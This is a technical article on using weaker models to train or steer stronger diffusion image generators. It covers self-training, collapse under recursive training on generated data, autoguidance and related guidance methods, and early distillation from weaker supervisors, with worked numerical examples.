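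The paper includes human judgements only of the SDXL that learned from its own pictures, not of the one that learned from SD v2. Three people compared the self-trained model with the untouched SDXL on 200 prompts. They preferred the self-trained model 241 times and the untouched one 114 times, with 245 ties.

### Why a perfect student would copy the weak generator

The training loss gives a more basic reason to doubt that a generator can surpass its supervisor in this way. As the first section showed, a denoiser minimises its loss by returning the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If the training images come from a weak generator, that average is over the weak generator's images, so a perfect student learns the weak generator's estimates. Sampling with these estimates produces the same kinds of picture as the weak generator, in the same proportions and with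 the same faults. If a strong student starts with estimates closer to the average over real images, training removes the difference because it raises the loss.

A classifier partly avoids this problem because it chooses the most probable label. In the earlier beagle example, 57% correct labels were enough for the probe to choose "beagle" every time. A generator instead produces pictures in the proportions it has learned, so if 43% of its training pictures are faulty, about 43% of its output will be too.

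The one-pixel image from the first section, which is equally likely to be black or white in the real data, shows this in numbers. Suppose that the weak generator draws white only 10% of the time. For a student that learns from its pictures, the ideal estimate changes from tanh((1 − t) · x_t / t²) to

tanh((1 − t) · x_t / t² − 1.10)

where 1.10 is half the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1. The table compares the estimates for a noisy value of 0.2.

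| Noise level | Trained on real images | Trained on the weak generator's images |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9 | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| t = 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

At the high noise level, the student's estimate is now close to black instead of mid-grey. At the low noise level, where the pixel is already clearly white, the weak generator's bias makes almost no difference. A student of any size that fits these estimates perfectly will draw white one time in ten.

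So any improvement must come from something other than a perfect fit. For example, fine-tuning may be too limited to overwrite what the student has already learned. Suppose the student draws white half of the time at first, and training stops when that share has fallen to 30%. The student is still better than its supervisor, but worse than it was before. Limited fine-tuning cannot improve the proportions in this example, but it can preserve most of the student's strengths while the student learns something useful from the same pictures, such as how to match a prompt more closely.

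Li and colleagues found some evidence that fitting the pictures more closely is harmful. When they trained one LoRA on all five sets with SD v2 as both supervisor and student, the DSG score was 74.4 with thin matrices of size 128 and 74.9 with size 256, but 71.5 with size 640. The largest LoRA may have needed different training settings, though.

Prompts can also correct the balance of the training pictures. If half of the prompts ask for a white pixel and the weak generator follows them, half of the pictures will be white. Whoever wrote the prompts then supplies the correct proportion.

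A filter can also restore the balance after the pictures are generated. Out of 100 pictures from the weak generator, about 10 are white and 90 black, so keeping all the white ones and only 10 of the black ones evens them out. This works only if the right proportion is known and the generator sometimes draws white. In SELMA, keeping only pictures with high scores for faithfulness and visual quality made no real difference to SDXL, which had a DSG score of 80.3 with the filter and 80.2 without it. However, this test used SDXL's own pictures, and SD v2's might have had more faults to remove.

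Guidance may have contributed too. SD v2 generated its pictures with a guidance weight of 7.5, so they probably followed the prompts better than unguided pictures would have. SDXL therefore learned from an improved version of its supervisor, although strong guidance also makes pictures less varied.

Each of the five scores in the SELMA test applies to one picture at a time, so none would reveal a loss of variety. A student that drew the same dog for every prompt about dogs could still score well. The closest thing to a check on variety was a measure of gender bias, which compares the attributes that a generator gives to men and women. SD v2 was slightly less biased after training on its own pictures (0.044) than after training on the datasets' pictures (0.050).

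### Repeated training on generated pictures

Burns and colleagues improved their chess results by bootstrapping, in which each student labels data for the next. A similar chain of generators can fail badly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a series of generators, each starting from scratch and learning from pictures made by earlier ones. They used StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, for faces, and a diffusion model for handwritten digits.

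Precision measures quality as the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall measures diversity as the share of real pictures that resemble generated ones. When each model learned only from generated pictures, both measures fell with every generation and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) rose. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew more obvious, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible.

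With a guidance weight of 2, the generated digits kept their quality but lost diversity even faster than without guidance, and FID still rose. A similar setting in StyleGAN2 had the same effect on the faces.

Alemohammad and colleagues explain this with a model that learns only a mean and a variance. Each generation estimates them from a limited number of samples drawn from the generation before. The estimates are slightly wrong each time, so the mean drifts at random. They prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero, even if every sample is a fair draw. If each generation also samples with its variance reduced to a fraction λ, to imitate the effect of guidance, the expected variance is multiplied by λ each generation. With λ = 0.7, only about 17% is left after five generations.

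Rare kinds of picture are especially likely to be lost. If the weak generator in the one-pixel example draws white 10% of the time and the next model learns from 20 of its pictures, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of them is white. A model trained on those pictures would not learn to draw white, and neither would its successors.

Alemohammad and colleagues found that including the same real pictures in every generation's training data slowed the decline but did not stop it. Adding enough fresh real pictures each time kept quality and diversity steady. A modest number of generated pictures could then improve the results, but too many made them worse.

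In these experiments, each model had the same design as the one before, so there was no stronger student, and each started from random weights. In SELMA's test, SDXL had extensive pretraining, changed only through a LoRA, and went through a single round. The decline in these chains therefore doesn't contradict SELMA's results, but it is a good reason not to use SDXL's pictures to train the next model in the same way.

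Repeated fine-tuning seems safer than repeated training from scratch. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Bertrand and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning does not necessarily lead to collapse if the share of generated data is low enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites work in which adding generated data to the original data, instead of replacing it, limited how far models drifted. Such a limit is compatible with the slower decline that Alemohammad and colleagues saw, since a decline can continue for several generations and then level off.

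*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) points out that a chain of models stabilised with real data still gets no better than its first member. Doing better usually requires outside information, for example from a verifier that selects which generated pictures to use. The paper's own method steers the model away from generated pictures. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) cites a later finding that generated data can be enough on its own if it is verified and carefully selected. Both points fit the one-pixel example, in which the filter had to be given the correct proportion of white.

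A strong student may be at greater risk of model collapse than a weak one. Burns and colleagues found that larger language models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), larger generative models tend to make collapse worse. *Context Collapse* describes a theoretical result in which a training set with as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the set grows. In that analysis, the effect is worse for larger models, as long as they are too small to fit their training data exactly. It is unclear how far this applies to image generators, because most theory on mixtures of real and synthetic data concerns regression or simple statistical models, according to *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026).

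Counting how often each kind of picture appears may not be enough to detect a loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained a generator on small pictures of clothing and accessories. Each round mixed fresh real pictures with the previous model's output, some of it deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The distortion had caused the classifier to label other items as bags, which kept the count high.

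### Generated pictures in large training sets

Companies that train image generators on pictures from the web face a similar problem, because many of those pictures now come from other generators, often older and weaker ones. The companies generally try to remove these generated pictures.

LongCat-Image is an image generator trained on about 1.2 billion samples. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) states that even a small share of AI-generated pictures in the training data gave the model's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, so the developers built a detector to remove them. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), they also found that contaminated data made the model settle too early into a narrow style, which limited how realistic later fine-tuning could make it. They later used the detector in reinforcement learning to steer the generator away from pictures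 that look artificial.

The survey describes similar precautions at several other companies. The HunyuanImage 3.0 team discards an entire source if too many of its pictures are AI-generated, because detectors miss some of them. *LPM* (2026), which describes a video restoration model, excludes generated images because they often have overly smooth surfaces and too little fine, irregular detail.

This experience and SELMA's results may both be right, because they concern different qualities. DSG and TIFA check whether the right objects are present, so a dog with greasy fur would still pass. Training on SD v2's pictures could have taught SDXL to include everything in the prompt while making its textures slightly worse. The drop in PickScore is consistent with that but too small to confirm it.

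In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) use flawed pictures only at noise levels where their faults do little damage. Heavy noise hides fine detail, so the denoiser can still learn overall layout from a picture with poor textures. To find out how much noise is enough, they train a classifier to distinguish good pictures from flawed ones at every noise level. An output of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell them apart. They use the flawed pictures only above the noise level at which the classifier's average output for them passes 0.45.

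At low noise levels, the method relies on a different property. The denoiser needs to see only a small patch around each pixel, so the picture as a whole doesn't have to be realistic. If small patches of generated pictures are indistinguishable from patches of real ones, the generated pictures are safe to use at these noise levels. Similarly, in the one-pixel example, the weak generator drew the wrong proportion of white pixels, but its pictures barely changed the estimates at low noise.

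Daras and colleagues report better quality and more diversity in text-to-image generation than when all the pictures count equally. Their method suits blur better than faults in colour or contrast, which remain visible through much more noise. Between the two ranges of noise where flawed pictures help, there is usually a gap where the model has to learn from good pictures alone. The method therefore needs pictures known to be good, which a student learning only from a weak generator would not have.

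## Steering generation away from a weaker model's prediction

In the SELMA test, SDXL learned from images made by a weaker generator. A weak generator can also help a stronger one as an example of what to avoid. At each sampling step, both models estimate the clean image from the same noisy one, and the sampler pushes the strong model's estimate away from the weak model's. The strong model's weights do not change.

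Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, called this autoguidance. The rule is

guided estimate = (1 + a) · D_strong − a · D_weak

where D_strong and D_weak are the two denoisers' estimates and a sets the strength. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a = w − 1, except that a weak reference model's estimate replaces the estimate without a prompt. Both models receive the same prompt or class label.

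### Autoguidance on ImageNet

The main experiments used EDM2, a family of ImageNet generators in several sizes. Karras and colleagues guided the S-sized model with the next size down, XS, which they trained only a sixteenth as much. The table shows the FIDs.

| Generator | Image size | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 512 × 512 | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.34 |
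| EDM2-XXL | 512 × 512 | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S | 64 × 64 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| EDM2-S without class labels | 512 × 512 | 11.67 | not applicable | 3.86 |

The FIDs of 1.25 and 1.01 were records in 2024. With autoguidance, the small generator also beat the unguided XXL model. Most of the benefit came from cutting the reference model's training short. A full-size reference model with little training gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller, fully trained one gave 2.13. Training the reference model on less data did not seem to help.

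The reference model added 3.6% to the training compute of EDM2-S and about 11% to that of EDM2-XXL. Autoguidance preserved more variety than classifier-free guidance, which tends to push each class towards a few typical compositions. For text-to-image generation, Karras and colleagues published only sample pictures from the generator DeepFloyd IF. They point out that early snapshots of large generators, which would make the best reference models, are rarely available.

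### The argument from aligned errors

According to Karras and colleagues, a model can be steered towards better images using a weaker version of itself because the weaker version makes broadly the same errors in the same places, only larger. Training heavily penalises a generator for leaving out any of its training images, so a generator with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken images. A weaker version spreads it even more widely, so the difference between the two models' estimates tends to point towards realistic images.

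Suppose the strong model's estimate is off by e and the weak model's by 3e, in the same direction. The guided estimate is then off by

(1 + a) · e − a · 3e = (1 − 2a) · e

The error is zero at a = 0.5. At a = 1 it is −e, as large as without guidance but in the opposite direction, and any larger a makes the estimate worse than no guidance. In general, if the weak error is k times the strong one, the best strength is a = 1 / (k − 1).

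If the two errors are unrelated, guidance cannot cancel them. Suppose the strong model's error has size 1 and the weak model's has size 3, at right angles to each other. The squared error of the guided estimate is (1 + a)² + 9a², which is 4.5 at a = 0.5, so the size of the error rises from 1 to about 2.1. Any positive a increases the error. The best choice is a = −0.1, which moves the estimate slightly towards the weak model's, as in a weighted average of two independent measurements.

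Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between. If c is the cosine of the angle between the errors, the squared error is

(1 + a)² − 2a(1 + a) · k · c + a² · k²

and a small positive a helps only if c is greater than 1/k. The table shows what happens with k = 3 and a = 0.5.

| Cosine between the errors | Error relative to the strong model alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.78 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2.1 |

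With a cosine of 0.5, some guidance can still help, but the best strength is only about 0.07, which removes less than 2% of the error.

Karras and colleagues tested the argument by deliberately damaging EDM2-S. They made a strong model by randomly switching off 5% of the network's activations (dropout), which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and a weak one by switching off 10%, which raised it to 15.00. Steering the strong model away from the weak one brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance also worked when they instead increased the noise in the strong model's inputs by 10% and in the weak model's by 20%. The best guidance strength in that test was a = 1, the value the formula gives if twice the damage causes twice the error. When one model had dropout and the other had extra noise, guidance did not help at any strength.

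A reference model must therefore make the same kinds of errors as the main model, but more strongly. In *In-situ Autoguidance*, Gu and Hou (2025) tried to avoid training a reference model by switching on dropout in an undamaged EDM2-S and using the result as the weak estimate. They describe this as the ultimate form of compatible degradation, but the FID was 2.57, no better than without guidance. On FD-DINOv2, a similar measure based on a newer network, the score worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. The comparison is a little unfair because the baseline had been tuned separately for each measure. An ordinary generator's errors come from limited capacity and training, and dropout apparently does not exaggerate those errors.

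### Better pictures from worse estimates

The argument predicts that guidance should make each estimate more accurate. In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) found that it usually made estimates less accurate. They added noise to real images and measured how well guided models recovered them. For most of the models and guidance methods they tested, the most accurate setting was a = 0 or below, as it would be if the errors were largely unrelated. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at its published guidance weight, guidance increased the error at every step, by up to a factor of four. Guidance clearly improves the pictures despite these larger errors.

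Backour and colleagues propose that guidance restores variation lost in denoising. An ideal denoiser returns an average, and averages vary less than the things averaged. In the one-pixel example, the real pixels are −1 or +1, with a variance of 1, but at t = 0.9 the ideal estimates have a variance of only about 0.01. This lack of variation harms the result when the sampler has a limited number of steps.

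They treat a trained denoiser's estimate as the average of only m clean images that could have produced the noisy one, where m is larger for the better-trained model. Its random error then has the same shape as the spread of those images, but with 1/m of the variance. If the two models' errors are independent, the guided estimate has the full spread when

(1 + a)² / m_strong + a² / m_weak = 1

With m_strong = 16 and m_weak = 4, this gives a ≈ 1.5. The sampler now moves towards something more like a single plausible image than an average of them. Its estimate is further from the average, so the squared error is higher, but the picture is better.

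In practice m is unknown, so the researchers choose the weight at which guided estimates vary as much as real data. Without any tuning, this rule closely matched the published weights of 11 generators of images, video, audio and motion. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it gave w = 7.44, compared with the usual 7.5. The rule fits autoguidance less well, since the weights that give EDM2 its lowest FIDs are smaller than those the rule gives.

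The equation also has a negative solution (a ≈ −1.9 in the example), which steers the weak model away from the strong one. Backour and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a generator trained on Creative Commons images. Steering either model away from the other improved both FID and FD-DINOv2, while every blend of the two was worse than either alone. Shared errors cannot easily explain a gain in both directions. Not every pair of models behaves this way, and they do not know what distinguishes the pairs that do.

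*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that autoguidance over-saturates images when the guidance strength w exceeds about 2. Measured by length, 50–60% of the difference between the strong and weak estimates lies along the strong estimate, so adding more of that difference mainly makes the strong estimate larger. The paper counters this with a projection that needs no extra predictions.

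### Weak-to-Strong Diffusion

Bai, Sugiyama and Xie (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection*, cite Burns and colleagues' experiment as a precedent and use the term "weak-to-strong" for steering. They assume that the gap between a weak model and a strong one resembles the gap between the strong model and an ideal one. Because the ideal model is unavailable, they compute the gap between the two existing models and add it to the sample.

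In the notation of the aligned errors, the gap from the weak model to the strong model is e_strong − e_weak, and the gap from the strong model to the ideal is −e_strong. These gaps are equal only if the weak error is twice the strong one.

The method repeats three operations as it samples:

1. The strong model denoises the sample from noise level t to a slightly lower level s.
2. The weak model runs the same step in reverse, which is called inversion, and returns the sample to level t.
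3. The strong model denoises the returned sample.

If both models were the same, inversion would undo the first operation and nothing would change. With different models, the returned sample has shifted by (t − s) · (v_strong − v_weak), where v is the predicted velocity. Adding the final denoising step gives a total movement, for small steps, of

(t − s) · (2 · v_strong − v_weak)

This is autoguidance with a = 1. The methods differ in where they evaluate the predictions, since inversion uses the weak model on a less noisy sample and the last operation uses the strong model on a shifted one. Bai and colleagues regard the mechanisms as fundamentally distinct and compared them at a = 1, using SDXL as the weak model and a fine-tuned SDXL as the strong one. On HPSv2, a version of the Human Preference Score, the strong model scored 32.80 alone, 32.17 with autoguidance and 33.60 with their method.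 These differences between the methods evidently affect the results, though a smaller a might have suited autoguidance better.

Each detour adds two predictions, so sampling with T steps, of which λ include the detour, takes T + 2λ predictions. With the usual settings of T = 50 and λ = 49, that is 148 predictions instead of 50. To compare the methods at equal running time, the researchers halved the number of steps and used the detour in only half of those. The method still had a higher HPSv2 score than ordinary sampling.

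### How good is the assumption?

To check the assumption, Bai and colleagues trained three models on CIFAR-10 for 100, 300 and 500 epochs (passes through the data) and treated them as weak, strong and ideal. The angle between the weak-to-strong and strong-to-ideal gaps was below 90° throughout. This guarantees that a small enough step in the weak-to-strong direction brings the strong model closer to the ideal, but not necessarily by much. At 60°, the best possible step removes 13% of the distance to the ideal, and at 80° only 1.5%. The 500-epoch model is also only a rough stand-in for an ideal model, because it may share many faults with the other two.

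In another test, the strong model was trained on 5,000 pictures of horses and 2,500 of cars, and the weak model on 5,000 of horses and 500 of cars. Steering away from the weak model brought the output close to equal numbers of each. This is an improvement if the output should be evenly split, but a distortion if horses really are twice as common as cars, because the strong model was then already right. The gap between the two models is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

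### One model at two settings

Bai and colleagues apply the method to many kinds of pair, and several of them involve only one generator:

- a fine-tuned generator and its original, such as Juggernaut-XL and SDXL
- a generator with a LoRA at a strength of 0.8 and the same generator with it at −1.5
- a generator with a high guidance weight (5.5) and the same one with a weight of 0
- a detailed prompt, expanded by a language model, and the short original
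- a generator that also follows an outline drawing and the same one without the drawing

They also used DiT-MoE-S, a generator that normally sends its input to the two most suitable of eight sub-networks. Steering it away from the predictions of a weak version that used the two least suitable ones lowered its FID from 15.1 to 9.1.

Juggernaut-XL wins up to 90% of comparisons with its own ordinary output, as judged by the HPSv2 model on a test set of 100 prompts. The table shows the two differences behind that figure separately.

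| Difference between the strong and weak versions | HPSv2 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary sampling) | 31.64 | – |
| Weights (Juggernaut-XL and SDXL) | 32.10 | 76% |
| Guidance weight (5.5 and 0) | 32.82 | 84% |
| Both | 32.96 | 90% |

The guidance setting alone gives about 90% of the total gain in score, so most of the improvement does not need a weaker model. A guidance weight of 0 gives the estimate without a prompt, so for small steps, steering away from that estimate amounts to raising the guidance weight from 5.5 to 11. An ordinary run at 11 would show whether the steering adds anything beyond the higher weight, but the published tables do not include one.

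When the pair does consist of two models, we would also expect a higher preference score because of how the stronger model was tuned. Juggernaut-XL differs from SDXL largely because its makers tuned it to produce pictures that people like. Moving further in the same direction exaggerates that tuning, which may raise preference scores whether or not the pictures become more realistic.

The video experiment shows more clearly how a "weak" model can be better in some respects. Bai and colleagues used AnimateDiff, which turns image generators into video generators, with Juggernaut-XL as the strong model and SDXL as the weak one. They scored videos generated from 200 prompts in VBench, a set of automatic tests.

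| VBench measure | SDXL | Juggernaut-XL | Juggernaut-XL steered away from SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of the subject | 91.4% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Aesthetic quality | 55.3% | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| Image quality | 58.4% | 64.2% | 64.7% |
| Dynamic degree (videos with substantial motion) | 45.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |

Juggernaut-XL's videos look better but barely move, and steering away from SDXL made them more attractive and even more static. The loss of motion may account for some of the gain in consistency, since a still subject is easy to keep consistent. The paper attributes a tiny drop in motion smoothness to Juggernaut-XL's limitations compared with SDXL, but SDXL had the lower smoothness score, so that explanation fits the drop in dynamic degree much better.

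### When to ignore the prompt

Classifier-free guidance and autoguidance both steer generation away from a worse estimate. In *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked when each is the better choice. Classifier-free guidance depends on the prompt because it gets the worse estimate by removing the prompt. Autoguidance gives the same prompt to a weaker model, so it does not have this dependence.

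The first tests used small networks trained to generate points on a plane, where each class of points forms a branching shape. With four classes of intricate shape and a well-trained network, classifier-free guidance crowded the points into the densest parts of each shape, while autoguidance kept them spread across the whole shape. With 24 simple classes and an eighth of the training, the network often put points in the wrong place. Classifier-free guidance moved them back to their class, but autoguidance left many of them misplaced. The two tests differ in both the number of classes and the amount of training, so they do not show which matters more.

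Autoguidance works very well on ImageNet but has not replaced classifier-free guidance in text-to-image systems, possibly because prompts are far more varied than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best generators fit those classes well, but without guidance a text-to-image model often fails to draw what the prompt describes.

With 12 classes of moderate complexity, each method failed in its own way, so the researchers combined them. Their method, Segmented Guidance, uses the formula

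guided velocity = v + (w − 1) · g

where v is the model's velocity with the prompt. Above a chosen noise level, g is the difference between v and the velocity without the prompt. Below that level, g is the difference between v and the velocity from a weaker model with the same prompt. The prompt matters most in the early steps, which settle what the picture contains. Each step still needs only two predictions, as in classifier-free guidance.

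For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Yuan, Huang and colleagues switched at t = 0.69. Their weak model was the generator with three layers skipped, because no separately trained weak model was available. The table gives results for 1,000 prompts from COCO. The aesthetic score rates a picture's appearance regardless of the prompt.

| High noise | Low noise | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
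| Remove the prompt | Remove the prompt | 29.22 | 5.28 |
| Skip layers | Skip layers | 27.30 | 5.71 |
| Remove the prompt | Skip layers | 29.74 | 5.72 |
| Skip layers | Remove the prompt | 27.39 | 5.37 |
| Remove the prompt | No guidance | 27.83 | 5.21 |
| No guidance | Skip layers | 26.05 | 5.69 |

Reversing the order loses most of the benefit. Compared with ordinary classifier-free guidance, the switch mainly improved appearance, and the two scored almost the same on GenEval (0.632 and 0.628). With the video generator Wan2.1, the switch raised the average of six VBench scores from 0.688 to 0.700. The dynamic degree score rose from 0.72 to 0.78, so steering away from a weaker prediction does not always suppress motion.

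Yuan, Huang and colleagues also measured the error in guided velocities relative to the ideal ones on ImageNet. Steering away from the model's prediction without the prompt reduced the error most at high noise, while steering away from a smaller, less-trained model's prediction reduced it most at low noise. Backour and colleagues found that guidance usually increases the error, but they used real images with added noise and mostly much larger weights. Yuan, Huang and colleagues used modest weights and measured the error while the model generated its own samples, which may already have deviated from the ideal path. Both results could hold if guidance corrects such deviations but makes predictions less accurate when there are none to correct.

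Backour and colleagues found that classifier-free guidance at the highest noise levels worsened FID on ImageNet, yet Segmented Guidance relies on it at those levels. The choice of metric may explain the conflict. FID gets worse when images lose variety, whereas HPSv2.1 scores each image separately and gives higher scores to those that closely match the prompt.

### What "weak" means, and whether anyone supervises

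In the original experiment, the weak supervisor was a less capable model that supplied answers. Almost anything that produces a second prediction can serve as a weak reference model. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares three such models. Autoguidance's lacks capacity, that of a later method called Internal Guidance lacks depth, and the paper's own lacks a learned summary of the image. In other pairs, the only difference is that the weak prediction is made without a prompt or a guidance weight. SDXL was the weak model in the video experiment even though it produced far more motion, and when Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas were paired, either could be the weak model.

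These methods are not weak supervision in Burns and colleagues' sense, because there are no weak labels and no student, and the strong model is already trained. The 2023 confidence loss lets a student depart from its supervisor's labels but always gives the weak label some positive weight in the target, whereas here the weak prediction has a weight of −a. PGR has no natural meaning either, because the relevant comparison is with the same strong model without guidance.

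The two procedures also rely on opposite kinds of error in the weak model. A student that imitates AlexNet does well if AlexNet's mistakes are hard to predict from the student's features, whereas autoguidance, if the argument from aligned errors is right, works because the strong model makes the same mistakes as the weak one to a lesser degree.

Real images and human preferences provide the supervision needed to decide which prediction to move away from and how far. When Bai and colleagues gave the supposedly weak version the higher LoRA strength or guidance weight, the pictures got worse. Karras and colleagues chose their settings with roughly 30,000 evaluations, each comparing 50,000 generated images with real ones. Even the rule that needs no such search takes its target variance from real data. If nobody could tell which of two models was better at a task, it would be unclear whether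 *a* should be positive or negative.

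## Using a weaker model while the generator is being trained

Autoguidance needs the weak reference model at every sampling step. If developers use a weak model during training instead, they can discard it afterwards. Two groups tried this in 2026. One briefly trained the strong model to imitate the weak one, and the other trained it to move away from the weak one. Both groups also trained the strong model on real images or true labels.

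### Imitating the weak model early in training

Li, Chai and Heide (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, set out to shorten training, not to improve the final model. They add a second term to the student's usual loss:

L = L_base + γ · λ(u) · L_distill

L_base is the ordinary training loss on the true data. L_distill measures how far the student's prediction is from a frozen weak supervisor's prediction on the same input. γ is constant, while λ depends on the stage of training, u. For a classifier, L_distill is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, with a temperature that falls from 6 to 1. For a diffusion model, it is the squared difference between the two models' predictions of the noise in an image.

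The weight λ rises during a short warm-up, stays constant for a while, and then decays. The warm-up prevents unstable updates at the start, and the decay keeps the supervisor from limiting the student later. Li and colleagues also regularly compare the student's validation score with the supervisor's. Once the student has matched or beaten it twice in a row, they set λ to zero and use ordinary training for the rest of the run.

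Researchers had already used similar schedules for language models. In *Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), a small model supervises a larger one with a weight that falls steadily to zero, because the larger model will eventually overtake it. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (2024) extends early distillation to larger language models and more text.

### How much time it saves

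The main measure is how long the student takes to reach a fixed target. The table gives the best classification result and all the main results for object detection and image generation. AP50 is a detection score that counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The detectors were trained on a small subset of the COCO dataset, and the generators on CIFAR-10.

| Student and supervisor | Target | Time without supervisor | Time with supervisor | Speedup | Best score without and with |
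|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 65% accuracy | 19 epochs | 4 epochs | 4.75 | 77.11%, 77.11% |
| RetinaNet-R50, RetinaNet-R34 | AP50 of 20% | 10 epochs | 6 epochs | 1.67 | 22.55%, 30.67% |
| Faster R-CNN-R50, Faster R-CNN-R18 | AP50 of 20% | 4 epochs | 3 epochs | 1.33 | 35.97%, 36.72% |
| Diffusion model, smaller diffusion model | FID of 60 | 16,000 steps | 6,000 steps | 2.67 | 52.27, 47.22 |
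| Wider diffusion model, same supervisor | FID of 60 | 18,000 steps | 12,000 steps | 1.50 | 53.49, 47.67 |

The paper reports speedups of up to 4.8 times for classification, 1.7 times for detection and 2.5 times for generation. The 4.8 figure depends heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. It came from Muon, a recent optimiser. With the same two networks, the speedup was 2.86 times with AdamW and 1.62 times with plain stochastic gradient descent. Across all 11 classification experiments, the speedups ranged from 1.36 to 4.75 times, and the student's best accuracy changed by between −0.57 and +0.61 percentage points.

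The targets are also easy to reach. An accuracy of 65% is 12 points below what the ResNet-50 eventually reaches, so the speedup applies to the early part of training. An FID of 60 is very poor for CIFAR-10, where good generators score below 2. The detectors trained on only 5,000 images. Li and colleagues describe the generation results as "selected positive cases", so other pairs of generators may have gained less. The speedups also exclude the supervisor's own training, on the assumption that developers already have a supervisor from an earlier project.

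### How weak the supervisor should be

Supervisors worked best when their scores were up to about 15% worse than the score the student reaches without help. The table shows the speedups for three strengths of supervisor.

| Task | Too weak | Suitably weaker | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.51 | 4.75 | 1.05 |
| Detection | 1.11 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Generation | 0.80 | 2.67 | 1.00 |

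A value below 1 means the supervisor slowed the student down. With the weakest classifier as supervisor, the ResNet-50 took 37 epochs instead of 19 to reach 65% accuracy. The project page for *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* gives that supervisor's accuracy as 61.4%, about 20% below the student's final accuracy in relative terms.

The detection results are the best-controlled comparison, because the three supervisors were snapshots of one network at different points in its training. Their AP50 scores were about 12.8%, 19.5% and 26.2%. The last was higher than the unaided student's best score of 22.55%, even though the student was the larger network. In classification, the "too strong" case used a different student, a small MobileNetV2 supervised by a ResNet-50, so the drop in speedup may not be due to the supervisor alone.

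Li and colleagues suggest that a supervisor has to be both informative and easy to follow. The suitable classifier's predictions were more certain than the weakest classifier's and less certain than the strongest's. This fits the explanation, but three supervisors are too few to confirm it. The choice of target may also matter. A supervisor 15% weaker than a student with 77.1% accuracy has an accuracy of about 65.5%, just above the 65% target. Every supervisor in the recommended range had therefore reached the target, while the one that slowed the student down had not.

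Work on language models also suggests that a supervisor can be too weak. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, kept the supervisor throughout pretraining and mixed its predictions with the true next words at a constant weight. Their student, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens (pieces of text). At a weight of 0.2, a supervisor with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training raised the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by a relative 1.3% on average, but made it about 1.2% worse at predicting new text from the same source as its training data. Training the supervisor on only 10 billion tokens made the student worse on every measure.

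The strongest supervisor did not improve the student most. Among supervisors trained on 300 billion tokens, the largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 2.8%, while one the same size as the student improved it by 4.3%. Lu and Liu chose the best of six weights separately for each measure, so gains of around 1% may partly reflect that choice.

### Moving the target past the real image

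He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, use the weak model in the opposite way. They first train a smaller denoiser in the ordinary way and freeze it. They then train the strong denoiser towards

target = (1 + a) · x₀ − a · D_weak(x_t)

where x₀ is the real image, x_t is the noisy version that both denoisers receive, and a is usually 0.4. This is the formula for autoguidance with the real image in place of the strong model's estimate. If a real pixel is 1 and the weak model estimates 0.6, the target is 1.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.16. The strong model therefore learns to aim beyond the real value, in the direction away from the weak model's mistake. Generators that predict velocity use the same formula with velocities.

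A student that fitted this target perfectly would do worse than one that fitted real images perfectly. Averaged over all the clean images that could have produced x_t, the target is

D_ideal + a · (D_ideal − D_weak)

so a perfect fit would be wrong by a times the weak model's error. The method can help only because real training stops before the fit is perfect.

### The theorem, one component at a time

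He and colleagues treat the ideal denoiser as a sum of components that training learns at different speeds. Suppose ordinary training learns a fraction h of some component, and the weak model, which stopped earlier, learned only h_weak. Training on the shifted target for the same time as the ordinary model then gives

h · [1 + a · (1 − h_weak)]

where 1 would be exactly right. If h is 0.8 and h_weak is 0.5, setting a to 0.4 gives 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The error has fallen from 0.2 to 0.04. With a = 1, the result is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which overshoots by 0.2 and is as wrong as ordinary training. The best value here is a = 0.5, which gives exactly 1.

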